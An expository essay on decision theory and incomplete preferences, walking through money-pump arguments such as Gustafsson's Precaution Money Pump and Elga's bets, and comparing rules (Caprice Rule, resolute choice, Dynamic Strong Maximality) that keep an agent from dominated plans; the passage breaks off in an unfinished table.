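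Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities. His main premise is that any such agent would accept at least one of the bets. He admits he has no further argument for it and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly. According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both bets, because Levi sees no obligation to use the same probability for both decisions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

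Whether foresight removes the loss depends on the rule for choosing:

- **Highest worst expected value.** If the agent considers each bet by itself, it must refuse both, because each has a negative expected value at one end of the range. If it looks ahead, it sees that after accepting the dry bet it would accept the rain bet too, which raises its worst expected value from −$5 to $5. It therefore accepts both.
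- **Maximality.** Looking ahead does not help by itself, because the agent cannot predict what it will do about the rain bet.
- **Maximality with precautionary backward induction.** Refusing the dry bet might lead to refusing both, which is worse than accepting both. Accepting it cannot lead to anything worse than an outcome of refusing it. The agent must therefore accept the dry bet, and may then accept or refuse the rain bet.

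Precaution prevents the loss while leaving the agent's probabilities imprecise, but it makes the order of the offers matter. If the rain bet comes first, the agent must accept it, by the same reasoning. The agent can then end up with only the rain bet, which was impossible when the dry bet came first, even though the same four plans are available in both cases.

Elga also considers evaluating each bet at the midpoint of the range, which is 45% here. The agent would then accept both bets. But it would also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and Elga finds this as odd as having an exact probability on such vague evidence.

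The amount at risk depends on how imprecise the probability is. Elga says that suitable bets exist for any imprecise probability, but narrower ranges require smaller sure gains. If the range runs only from 49% to 51%, the two bets could each win $12.625 or lose $12.375. Each bet is optional on its own, and taking both guarantees a gain of only 25 cents. A designer who can tolerate small losses may therefore tolerate some imprecision.

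### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's main argument for completeness uses a tree in which the precaution causes the loss. Kay again holds the seven-day holiday, A. She receives up to four offers, and accepting one ends the series. If she refuses all four, she keeps A.

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (9, 4) | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | A−− (8, 3) | Go to node 3 |
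| 3 | B (5, 10) | Go to node 4 |
| 4 | B− (4, 9) | Keep A (10, 5) |

Kay works backwards, using precautionary backward induction:

- **Node 4.** She has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either.
- **Node 3.** Refusing B might leave her with B−, which is worse, and cannot give her anything she prefers to B. She therefore takes B.
- **Node 2.** Refusing now leads to B. She has a gap between A−− and B, so she might choose either.
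- **Node 1.** Refusing A− might leave her with A−−, which is worse, and cannot give her anything she prefers to A−. She therefore takes A−.

Kay gives up a day of her holiday at the first node, although she could have kept all seven days by saying no four times. She does not expect to keep A, because she would first have to pass node 3, where she would take the painting course to avoid the risk of a worse one. From node 1, she can therefore expect only the course or the five-day holiday. She gives up one day to avoid the risk of losing two, a risk that comes entirely from her own later choices.

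The loss can be much larger than one day. Suppose the four offers, from first to last, are A soured by six points on each score, A soured by seven, B soured by three and B soured by four. Their scores are (4, −1), (3, −2), (2, 7) and (1, 6). The same reasoning applies at each node, so Kay accepts the first offer and loses six points on both scores. The option she accepts is worse than B on both scores, so there is no longer a gap between it and B. Gustafsson notes that a trader can also make the first payment ruinous by extending the series backwards, provided that small differences in money do not remove the gaps.

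One might object that Kay should not trust herself to choose rationally at node 4 if she can get there only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson answers with an argument that assumes she is rational, and trusts her own rationality, only at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice:

1. Suppose she can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 in this way. At node 4, she might choose A or B−, so refusing B at node 3 is irrational. But then she cannot reach node 4 without an irrational choice, which contradicts the supposition.
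2. Suppose she can reach nodes 2 and 3. Since node 4 is out of reach, refusing at node 3 must be irrational, so she would take B there. At node 2, she might then take A−− or refuse it. This makes refusing A− at node 1 irrational, which is another contradiction.
3. Suppose she can reach only node 2. Refusing there must be irrational, so she would take A−−. She prefers A−, so refusing at node 1 is again irrational.

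Each supposition fails, so Kay cannot even reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Rationality requires her to accept the first offer.

Her loss is forced only because she takes precautions. Other ways of choosing lead to different results in the same tree:

| How Kay chooses | Where she may end up |
|---|---|
| Naively | A, B or B− |
| Treating each acceptable later move as equally likely | Any of the five outcomes |
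| By precautionary backward induction | A− only |
| By keeping to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it | A or B |

A naive Kay refuses the first two offers because she hopes to keep A. She may later end up with B− after passing up B, but she never pays to keep a version of the holiday she already has. If she treats her later moves as equally likely, going on from node 1 is worth (7, 5.75). She has a preferential gap between that and A−, so she may pay at node 1 but does not have to. To show that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson therefore has to show that rationality requires her to pay as a precaution.

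### Deriving the precaution

Gustafsson derives a narrow version of the precaution, which is all he needs for the tree above. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between a soured version, X−, and some other option, Y. If the agent does not prefer Y to X−, it must take X. He calls this Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. In the single-souring tree, the argument goes as follows:

1. If Kay swaps A for B and then B for A−, her sequence of choices is irrational.
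2. If her preferences and beliefs are not irrational, at least one of the choices in that sequence must be.
3. The second choice is not irrational, because she has a gap between A− and B, and A is no longer available.
4. The first choice is therefore irrational if she goes on to take A−.
5. Whether a choice is irrational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first choice is therefore irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

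The full argument for completeness combines these steps with the four-node tree. Its premises are:

| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| A gap remains after some souring of one option | Distinguishes gaps from indifference |
| If so, it also remains after some souring of the other | Makes sure that gaps such as A ∥ B− and A−− ∥ B exist |
| Separability | Leaves both options open at nodes 2 and 4 |
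| Taking X− after passing up X in such a tree is irrational | Starts the derivation of the precaution |
| An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, unless the preferences or beliefs are irrational (rational decomposition) | Places the fault in one of the choices |
| Whether a choice is rational does not depend on actual later choices | Extends the precaution to agents who would go on to keep B |
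| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices | Connects the four nodes |
| Paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational | Makes accepting A− count against Kay |
| The four-node tree is possible | Excludes outcomes that cannot occur in this order |
| Preferences that force irrationality in some possible situation are irrational everywhere | Moves from one tree to Kay's preferences in general |

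Under the last premise, how often Kay will meet such a trader doesn't matter. This makes sense if the question is whether her preferences are rational. A designer who wants to know how much an agent will lose in practice also needs to know how likely the agent is to face such trees.

### Separability

Gustafsson supports separability by asking which choice Kay should regret if she swaps A for B and then B for A−. He thinks she should regret the first, because that is when she gave up A, which she prefers to A−. A is no longer available at the second swap, so letting it influence her then would be like continuing a bad investment because of money already spent. Bradley attributes a related argument to Elga, who finds it implausible that an agent's past should change what rationality requires if its present options and preferences are the same.

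Gustafsson discusses one way of giving up separability that does not require Kay to act against any preference. Under this policy, which he calls the Conservative Approach, an agent departs from its plan only if it prefers to. Splitting assumes the same policy. If rationality requires it, Kay cannot rationally plan to keep A and then take B− at node 4, and the Precaution Money Pump stops working.

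He replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about taking B−. When Kay made her plan, she presumably ruled out B− only because she could get B. At node 4, B is no longer available, so this reason no longer applies.

This reply is persuasive against the claim that Kay must keep to her plan, but it does not show that she would be wrong to do so, since she has no preference for B− over A. A designer can therefore still avoid the loss by building an agent that keeps to its plans. But anyone who wants to block Gustafsson's argument about rationality has to defend the stronger claim that departing from the plan would be irrational.

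### Independence from future choices

Gustafsson once held that swapping A for B is irrational if the agent later takes A−, but permissible if it later keeps B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a present choice depend on future events, though he says the agent's beliefs about its later choices can matter.

The principle is plausible, but it gives a surprising result when combined with the other premises. Suppose Kay knows that she always breaks ties in favour of painting. She can then be certain that she will keep B if she swaps. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution still forbids the swap, because its derivation does not depend on what she believes about her later choice.

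Gustafsson suggests that this seems wrong only because people assume it would be irrational for Kay to ignore her tie-breaking rule, which would violate separability. But one can think it reasonable for her to rely on an accurate prediction without thinking it irrational for her to prove it wrong. The problem may instead be the claim that the sequence ending in A− is always irrational. If Kay had good evidence that she would keep B and then unexpectedly took A−, one could say that her prediction was reasonable but false.

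### Rational decomposition

Rabinowicz offered a counterexample, which Gustafsson discusses in a note, to the principle that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A above A−, and the other with A above A− above B. Swapping A for B is acceptable on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is acceptable on the second. But together the swaps replace A with A−, which is worse on both rankings, so the sequence is acceptable on neither. To make the example work for an agent with foresight, Rabinowicz adds that the agent wrongly expects to keep B.

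Gustafsson answers that a rule against the whole sequence would have no practical effect if it never prohibited a choice at any moment. This is a good reply if the rule has to guide an agent that decides one node at a time. It is less convincing for a designer, who can compare whole policies before the agent chooses and reject one that leads to A−.

One could also deny that the sequence is irrational. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, takes a similar view of cyclic preferences. He constructs a money pump that works even against an agent that uses backward induction, provided the exploiter keeps repeating offers the agent has refused. But he argues that being open to exploitation does not by itself show that the preferences are irrational. He also suggests that rationality applies to individual actions and not to the whole series. On this view, Kay's loss would be a disadvantage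 of having gaps in her preferences, and she would have to weigh it against the reasons for having them.

### Symmetric insensitivity to souring

The Precaution Money Pump requires gaps that remain when either option gets slightly worse. If A had a gap with B but was better than every soured version of B, Kay would keep A at node 4. Refusing the first two offers could then lead only to A or B, so she would have no reason to pay.

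Gustafsson considers a possible exception to this symmetry. Someone may be unable to compare existing with never existing, and there may be no slightly worse version of never existing. He replies that one can set such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could occur in a decision the agent might face.

For an agent whose preferences come from a finite set of utility functions, the premise holds whenever small enough sourings exist. When there is a gap between two options, each scores higher than the other on at least one function, and it still does after a small enough reduction. The premise can fail if the smallest possible loss is large. Suppose a course scores (5, 5.5) and the smallest loss is one point on each score. Souring A to (9, 4) preserves the gap, but souring the course to (4, 4.5) makes it worse than A on both scores.

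A trader can get around this by making the loss a matter of chance. If the course has only a one-in-four chance of losing the point, its expected scores are (4.75, 5.25), and the gap with A remains. Gustafsson mentions the same solution for money that comes only in whole units, and notes that the agent then loses only with some probability. A designer is therefore unlikely to escape the argument by using coarse units.

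### Which kind of coherence each test measures

| Test | Is the loss forced? | Does foresight remove it? | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single souring | No | Yes, with precaution | Never permitting a dominated plan |
| Holiday puzzle | No | No, even with precaution | Never permitting a dominated plan |
| Elga's bets, under maximality | No | Yes, with precaution | Never permitting a dominated plan |
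| Precaution Money Pump | Yes, if the agent takes precautions | No, because foresight with precaution causes it | Never forcing a dominated plan |

Each of these tests does more than check whether an agent's later choices match its earlier plans. If Kay sets out to get B and ends up with A−, she has departed from her plan. But in the Precaution Money Pump, she plans at the first node to take A− and then takes it, so a tester who checked only for broken plans would miss the one forced loss.

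The arguments assume separability. An agent with gaps in its preferences can pass all four tests if it violates separability by ruling out later moves that would complete a dominated plan. The results therefore show that satisfying separability can expose such an agent to avoidable losses, but not that every agent with gaps must incur them.

The strength of the case for completeness depends on whether merely permitting a dominated plan is a fault. If it is, at least in finite trees, the holiday puzzle is enough to make the case. Improving the holiday and then taking the course would then be irrational. By separability, Tuesday's choice is not at fault, so the reasoning behind the precaution makes it irrational to improve the holiday on Monday. The same reasoning makes it irrational to improve the course. Kay has to improve one of them, so the fault must lie in her preferences.

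Gustafsson does not take this shorter route. He limits his premise about sourings to trees in which the agent could have taken the better version at once, which excludes the holiday puzzle. He therefore needs the longer tree and the claim that a rational agent must give up B in the single-souring tree even when it knows it would not go on to choose A−.

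## Preventing losses by letting past choices count

Separability exposes Kay to losses because it lets her take A− after passing up A, and B− after passing up B. She can avoid these losses if her earlier choices restrict her later ones. Philosophers have proposed several rules that impose such restrictions, and one can compare them by applying each to the same decision trees.

Two of these trees are the single-souring tree, where Kay holds A and may swap it for B and then B for A−, and the Precaution Money Pump, with its four offers of A−, A−−, B and B−. A third, the single-sweetening tree, reverses the first. Kay holds the six-day holiday, A−, and may swap it for the painting course, B, and then B for the seven-day holiday, A. This tree tests whether a rule that protects her from bad swaps also makes her miss good ones.

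### Swapping only for something better

The simplest repair is the status quo rule, also known as the veto rule:

> Accept an offer only if you strictly prefer it to what you already have.

In the single-souring tree, Kay does not prefer B to A, so she keeps A. In the Precaution Money Pump, she prefers none of the four offers to A, so she refuses them all and keeps A.

The status quo rule fails in the single-sweetening tree. Kay does not prefer B to A−, so she refuses B and never gets the chance to swap it for A. She ends up with a six-day holiday when two swaps would have given her seven days. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent with the same pattern of preferences over pizzas. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If it holds mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first swapping to anchovy, the status quo rule leaves it with mushroom.

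Elga's two bets cause a similar problem. The agent has a preferential gap between accepting and refusing each bet, so it refuses both and misses a sure gain of $5.

The rule also needs a status quo, which the holiday puzzle lacks, since Kay has to improve one of the two boxes and neither is the default. But the rule is simple, because the agent doesn't need to remember anything or know what offers will come later. It suits an agent whose main risk is that a trader will leave it worse off through a series of trades, but not one that has to go through intermediate steps to reach something better.

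### Comparing whole sequences of trades

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's Caprice Rule applies the agent's preferences to sequences instead of single swaps:

> An agent may choose any available sequence of trades unless another available sequence gives an outcome that is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one.

In the single-souring tree, the possible outcomes are A, B and A−. A is better than A− on both scores, so Kay may end up with A or B. The single-sweetening tree has the same possible outcomes, so she may again end up with A or B but may not keep A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, A rules out A− and A−−, and B rules out B−, so she may end up with A or B.

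Once Kay is partway through a tree, the rule implies a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. This changes the reasoning in the Precaution Money Pump, starting at the last node and working backwards.

1. **Node 4.** Kay has turned down B, so she may not take B−. She keeps A.
2. **Node 3.** Taking B gives her B, and refusing it gives her A. She may do either.
3. **Node 2.** Refusing A−− leads to A or B. A is better than A−−, and B is not worse than it, so precaution tells her to refuse.
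4. **Node 1.** Refusing A− also leads to A or B, so precaution again tells her to refuse.

Kay is as cautious here as she was when she paid at node 1, but she can now rely on herself not to take B− at node 4, so going on no longer carries the risk she paid to avoid.

If Kay's preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against them. Suppose she is heading for an outcome, and at the start she preferred no available alternative to it. She can still reach that outcome, it is not worse than anything she has passed up, and nothing still available is better. She therefore always has a move that both the policy and her preferences allow.

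This guarantee does not cover mistakes. If Kay passes up A by accident and can now choose only between A− and A−−, the policy forbids both. A designer should add a fallback that picks the best of what remains, which here is A−.

One objection to the Caprice Rule is that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. The rule can still be applied if the agent can assign probabilities to future offers. Suppose Kay holds A− and can swap it for B, and someone may then offer her A for B, with probability q. If she plans to accept that offer, the swap gives her expected scores of (5 + 5q, 10 − 5q). When q is one half, these are (7.5, 7.5), and she has a gap between the swap and keeping A−, which scores (9, 4). When q is 0.8 or more, the swap is at least as good on the first score and better on the second, so the rule requires her to swap.

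### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice gets the same results by requiring Kay to adopt a plan and carry it out. In all three trees, she picks a plan to which she prefers no other, and every such plan ends in A or B.

McClennen developed resolute choice with other agents in mind, including those who violate independence. They may have to act against the preferences they have at the time. For example, the agent in Siniscalchi's urn case plans to bet on blue but prefers to bet on amber once it learns that the ball is not green. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of such resolve a fundamental problem. Seamus Bradley quotes a related criticism from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that choosing against one's preferences for the sake of a plan seems to defy the very notion of preference.

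These criticisms have much less force against Kay. Her preferences are transitive and stay the same, so following a plan that ends in A or B never requires her to refuse something she prefers. She only has to keep to the plan when a gap in her preferences would allow her to abandon it.

Resolute choice is also harder to compute. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that if an agent coordinates its decisions at different nodes, separability fails, and dynamic programming can be at best an auxiliary tool. Dynamic programming solves each part of a tree by itself and then combines the solutions. This matters less for an agent that uses maximality, because the backward procedure of Huntley and Troffaes still finds the acceptable plans. The agent then has to remember which plan it picked.

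A plan covers only the choices the agent foresaw. If Kay swaps A for B believing that no more offers are coming, and someone then offers her A−, her plan gives no guidance. The policy of never taking anything worse than what she has turned down still applies. To follow it, she only needs to keep a record of the options she has turned down, and she can delete any option that is worse than another on the record.

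### Adopting one completion

Kay could also deal with her gaps by settling on a complete ranking. Seamus Bradley describes two versions. On Sarah Moss's view, a person who makes a decision identifies with one admissible completion of their preferences and does what is best according to it. On the view that J. R. G. Williams seems to prefer, the person chooses first, and the choice changes their mind by removing every completion on which it was not best.

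Kay's completions are weightings of her two scores. If the first score has weight w, A is worth 5 + 5w, B is worth 10 − 5w and A− is worth 4 + 5w. On Moss's view, if Kay identifies with a weight of 0.7, she values A at 8.5 and B at 6.5, so she keeps A in the single-souring tree and refuses all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump. With a weight of 0.3, she takes B in both trees.

Williams's version protects Kay in the same way without fixing an exact weight. Swapping A for B is best only when w is 0.5 or less. On all the weightings that remain after the swap, B is worth at least 7.5 and A− at most 6.5, so Kay prefers B to A− and refuses the second swap. In the Precaution Money Pump, refusing B at node 3 is best only when w is 0.5 or more. A ranks above B− on all of these weightings, so she keeps A at node 4.

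*Choosing How to Choose* (2025) gives this approach some support. It finds that popular rules for imprecise probabilities often require an agent to adopt a strategy of picking in line with expected utility theory, and that picking at random among the options a rule does not reject is often impermissible. A version of the holiday puzzle shows how this can happen even when an agent makes only one choice. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Kay chooses between A and B− or between B and A−, and she decides on a policy before the toss.

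| If heads | If tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A− | (9.5, 4.5) |
| A | B | (7.5, 7.5) |
| B− | B | (4.5, 9.5) |
| B− | A− | (6.5, 6.5) |

Taking B− on heads and A− on tails is worse than taking A on heads and B on tails. Picking at random gives expected scores of (7, 7), so it is worse too. Each of the three remaining policies is best on some weighting. Kay therefore has a reason to coordinate her picks, although she will face only one of the two choices.

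Seamus Bradley objects that adopting a completion rules out compromises. If Kay always follows one weighting, she never takes the divided summer, C, when A and B are both available. Bradley also thinks these views require too large a change of mind, since Kay starts out unable to rank B and A− but has a definite preference after a single swap. If a designer wanted Kay's preferences to have this gap because the two goods really are hard to compare, the preferences no longer express part of what they were meant to.

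### Picking and commitment

Seamus Bradley tries to prevent the loss without changing Kay's preferences. He starts from a distinction that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977 between choosing, which requires a reason to take one option over another, and picking, which does not. A donkey between two identical bales of hay has no reason to take one over the other, but it does better to pick one than to starve.

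When options are equally good, any way of picking is fine. Bradley argues that when there is a gap between them, some ways of picking are more rational than others. He keeps most of the usual links between preference and choice:

- The agent must take an option it strictly prefers to all the others.
- It may take any option it weakly prefers to all the others.
- It may not take an option if it strictly prefers another available one.

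He gives up only the claim that every maximal option is permissible. If Kay has a preferential gap between two options, her preferences do not determine whether she may choose either one, and a procedure for picking has to settle it.

Ruth Chang had already suggested that when two items are on a par, a person's other choices constrain which of them it is rational to take. She also holds that people can create a reason for one option by an act of will, but only when their other reasons do not settle the choice. Bradley's version needs no act of will beyond the first choice. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, including ones they have never worked out. In the same way, if Kay improves the holiday on Monday, she is committed to not taking the unimproved course on Tuesday, whether or not she made a plan.

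In the single-souring tree, swapping A for B commits her to refusing A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, refusing B commits her to refusing B−, so she can count on keeping A if she turns down every offer. She ends up with A or B in both trees.

To explain why these commitments are needed, Bradley treats each completion as an adviser with a complete ranking. On Monday, all of Kay's advisers agree that she should not improve the holiday and then take the course, because B is better than B− on every weighting. Suppose she improves the holiday. An adviser with a weight of 0.3 had recommended improving the course and taking it, which it valued at 8.5. That is no longer possible, and the adviser values B− at 7.5 and A at 6.5, so it now recommends B−. The advisers no longer all advise against B−, although none of them has changed its ranking.

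The same picture shows why Kay can keep her commitment. If at least one adviser approves of a whole sequence, that adviser also approves of each step when Kay comes to it, so she never has to pick something that all her advisers reject. This argument does not cover compromises such as C, which no adviser ranks first. Bradley leaves a more general result to future work.

He also leaves open how strong a commitment is. It might create an obligation or only a mild recommendation, and it might weaken over time or yield to a change of mind. A person can act without settling these questions, but someone writing a program has to decide when a commitment lapses.

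### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a rule with formal guarantees. Petersen's *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

The rule builds on strong maximality, from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley designed strong maximality for preferences that may be intransitive, and gives the example of a teacher who knows only a range for each pupil's scores.

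| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher does not rank them against each other. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Richard Bradley thinks she can be rational without doing so.

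If the teacher has one prize to give, strong maximality first rules out Bob, because he ranks below Ann. It then rules out Carol, because she ranks equally with Bob, and would also rule out anyone who ranked equally with Carol. This leaves only Ann. If the choice were just between Ann and Carol, the teacher could pick either.

Richard Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this process always leaves at least one option on every menu if and only if the preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity, and it holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends the agent's preferences.

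Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. At each node, the agent may follow a plan if and only if:

- **(a)** the plan is strongly maximal among those still available; and
- **(b)** the plan, including the moves already made, did not lose to another plan at an earlier node, when more plans were available.

Condition (b) only breaks ties among plans that pass (a). After Kay has swapped A for B, taking A− and keeping B both satisfy (a). But at the start she preferred keeping A to the plan that ends in A−, so taking A− fails (b), and she keeps B. In the Precaution Money Pump, only the plans that end in A or B pass at node 1. If she turns down B, planning to keep A, then taking B− at node 4 satisfies (a) but fails (b), because the plan to take B was better.

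*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves the following results for agents that satisfy Suzumura consistency:

| How the agent chooses | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, by strong maximality | Certainty | Its preferences never force it into a loss, but they may permit one |
| Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | It can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others |
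| Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events with plan-independent probabilities | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and any plan it accepts later was acceptable earlier |
| By backward induction with splitting and strong maximality | Certainty | It may still follow a dominated plan |
| By backward induction with splitting and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | It reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
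| By backward induction with splitting and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events of any kind | It carries out only plans that are strongly maximal among the feasible ones |

Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump forces a loss on an agent that takes precautions against its own later choices. An agent that chooses one step at a time does not look ahead, so the result for that agent does not contradict Gustafsson's argument.

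The naive agent succeeds under certainty because an outcome that is strongly maximal on a menu stays strongly maximal when the menu shrinks. The agent therefore never has to abandon a good plan. Condition (b) excludes outcomes that become acceptable only because a better one is no longer available.

When chance events are involved, the naive agent needs plan-independent probabilities, meaning that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This holds for coin tosses and the weather, but not for accurate predictions of the agent's behaviour. Suppose a friend will give Kay a seven-day voucher only if the friend predicts that she will give one day back. At the start, Kay's best plan is to return a day, because this makes the gift likely. Once she has the voucher, she prefers to keep all seven days. An agent with complete preferences has the same problem.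 Backward induction removes the inconsistency by treating the plan to return a day as infeasible, but it does not get her the voucher.

Strong maximality with splitting is not enough because backward induction discards options at each choice point separately. Suppose the teacher can give Carol the prize now or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, the teacher discards Bob and then compares Ann with Carol. Both are acceptable, so Carol may get the prize, although the teacher would have eliminated her if all three pupils had been considered together.

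The agent can also strictly prefer another outcome to the one it gets, as in the earlier tree, where backward induction discards Y before comparing it with Z. Condition (b) fixes this by using the full list of plans, where Y still beats Z. When preferences are transitive, whatever beats Y also beats everything Y beats, so discarding Y does no harm.

The proofs assume stable preferences, finite trees and exact probabilities, so they do not directly cover Elga's agent, whose probability for rain is a range.

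A designer also has to store the agent's whole plan. In the coin tree with C improved to (8, 8), a program that checks only whether the next move belongs to some acceptable plan would let Kay mix A and B, a mix she should have rejected in favour of C.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Single souring | Precaution Money Pump | Single sweetening | What the agent has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
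| Status quo rule | A | A | A−, a loss | What it holds now |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | A or B | A or B | Future trades and options it has turned down |
| Resolute choice | A or B | A or B | A or B | Its plan |
| One completion | A or B | A or B | A or B | The completion it has adopted |
| Commitment in picking | A or B | A or B | A or B | What its earlier choices commit it to |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B | A or B | Its plan and the plans it rejected |

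The single-sweetening results assume that Kay knows the second offer is coming. She can avoid a souring she did not foresee by remembering what she has given up and comparing the new offer with it. But memory does not help if she fails to foresee a sweetening. If she thinks that swapping A− for B will be her last choice, she may keep A− and learn too late that B would have led to A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* attributes such losses to the agent's ignorance of the tree, since an agent with complete preferences can suffer them too.

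### Does this honour sunk costs?

All of these repairs except the status quo rule and adopting one completion make Kay refuse A− in a situation where someone else with the same options and preferences could accept it. Gustafsson likens this to honouring a sunk cost, and Elga finds it implausible. Hedden rejects it on the more general ground that all requirements of rationality concern the agent's mental state at a single moment.

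Defenders reply that past choices matter only when preferences don't settle what to choose. An investor who honours sunk costs puts more money into a failing project even though stopping would now be better, whereas Kay never turns down anything she prefers to what she has. After swapping A for B, she would accept a better painting course, and she might accept an eight-day holiday, because it is not worse than anything she has given up. Her past choices lead her to refuse only offers like A−, which she does not prefer to B and which would complete a dominated plan.

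Seamus Bradley adds that Kay has to pick somehow, so she may as well use a procedure that is good as a general policy. He compares this to exercising, which has benefits when done regularly even though there may be no strong reason to do it on a particular Tuesday. Since there is a gap between the options, no preference counts against following the policy this time. On his account, separability still governs choosing, and the past affects only picking.

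*Choices without preferences* (2025), a psychological study of arbitrary choice, also suggests that Kay's behaviour is not necessarily a mistake just because it resembles honouring sunk costs. It develops a rational analysis of decisions with incomplete preferences and uses it to help explain the sunk-cost effect and people's tendency to keep the status quo, both of which psychologists usually regard as anomalies. Some behaviour that looks like honouring sunk costs may therefore come from gaps in preference.

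The tie-breaking reply answers the charge that Kay acts against her own interests, but not Gustafsson's claim that taking A− would break no rule of rationality.

One could also try to satisfy separability by counting "A− after giving up A" as a different outcome from plain A−. Seamus Bradley rejects this, appealing to John Broome's principle that one should distinguish outcomes only when the difference justifies a preference. These two outcomes differ only in their history, so if separability is true, nothing justifies a preference between them.

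### An agent that has forgotten its past

Suppose Kay swaps A for B, a painting course, and then forgets her past. Someone now offers to swap her B for A−, a six-day holiday. The Caprice Rule, resolute choice and Dynamic Strong Maximality no longer protect her, because she doesn't remember A or her plan. She may take A− and end up with something worse than the A she gave up.

This supports the tie-breaking reply. If her earlier choice had given her a strong reason to refuse A−, it would be odd for that reason to vanish when she forgot the choice. But if the choice only gave her a way to break a tie, forgetting it leaves her with a tie, and she is no more irrational than a stranger who faces the same two options for the first time.

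The case also makes Hedden's objection less decisive. A Kay who remembers giving up A is in a different mental state from one who does not. Even if rationality depends only on current mental states, what is rational for each can still differ, provided that memories count. Seamus Bradley says that Hedden's view obviously entails separability, but this follows only if Kay's memory of what she turned down cannot affect what she should do, and Hedden needs a further argument for that.

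Kay may not need to remember her moves if she still knows the tree. When she reaches the second node of the single-souring tree, she can work out that she must have passed up A. The status quo rule protects her even if she has forgotten the tree, because she only has to compare A− with the course she holds. Adopting one completion also protects her, as long as she keeps the weighting. A designer whose agent loses its records between sessions could therefore use one of these two rules as a backup.

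### Accepting that a series can end badly

The opposite response is to leave Kay's choices unrestricted and deny that the loss shows any irrationality. Seamus Bradley reads Hedden and Ryan Doody as favouring this view of the holiday puzzle. Doody wrote a 2019 paper about why there seem to be norms of rationality that apply across time if there are none. On this view, it is rational for Kay to improve the holiday on Monday and to take the course on Tuesday. The two choices together have a bad result, but no further requirement applies to the pair.

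This avoids having to explain why the past matters. It also blocks the argument that preferences are irrational if they permit a loss, since a series of choices can be bad without any of them being a mistake. But most people find it hard to believe that nothing is wrong with passing up free money when you knew all the options in advance. Seamus Bradley starts from that intuition.

Even if Hedden is right about rationality, the losses can be large. Suppose a trader makes Kay a series of offers. Whenever she holds a holiday, the trader offers a painting course, and whenever she holds a course, a holiday. Each offer is soured by one point more on both scores than what she currently holds. If she starts with A, the first offer is B−, which scores (4, 9), and if she accepts it, the next is A−−, which scores (8, 3). There is always a preferential gap between what she holds and what she is offered,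 because holidays and courses lose value at the same rate. If Kay accepts each offer with a probability of one half, then after twenty offers she will have made ten swaps on average, and what she holds will be an average of ten points worse on both scores than the unsoured version.

If she refuses anything worse than what she has already given up, she swaps at most once. After she swaps A for B−, every holiday the trader offers is worse than A, so she turns them all down. She only needs to remember that she once had a seven-day holiday.

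## Checking whether the preferences stay incomplete

Once Kay has given up A for a painting course, most of the rules that protect her also make her refuse every shorter holiday. From then on she behaves much like someone who prefers painting courses. A designer who left gaps in her preferences on purpose therefore needs to know whether an agent that avoids dominated plans has in effect acquired complete preferences.

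### A contract that fills the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. Their example agent is two people who share a pizza. The pair receives three offers, each to swap its current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and accepts only if both people prefer the new pizza. Neither knows which offers will come, but they agree on how likely each one is.

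The status quo rule can leave this agent with mushroom when two swaps would have brought it pepperoni, which John and David both prefer. John vetoes the first swap, from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the second, from anchovy to pepperoni. Before trading starts, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If swaps from anchovy to pepperoni are the more common kind, David loses too much anchovy, so the contract makes the vetoes lapse at random. The pair sets the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom.

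The same thing can happen to Kay. Suppose she receives A−, A or B with equal probability, and then gets one offer to swap. The offer is A with probability 1/2, and A− or B with probability 1/4 each. She swaps A− for A under all of the following policies.

| Policy | Chance of A− | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
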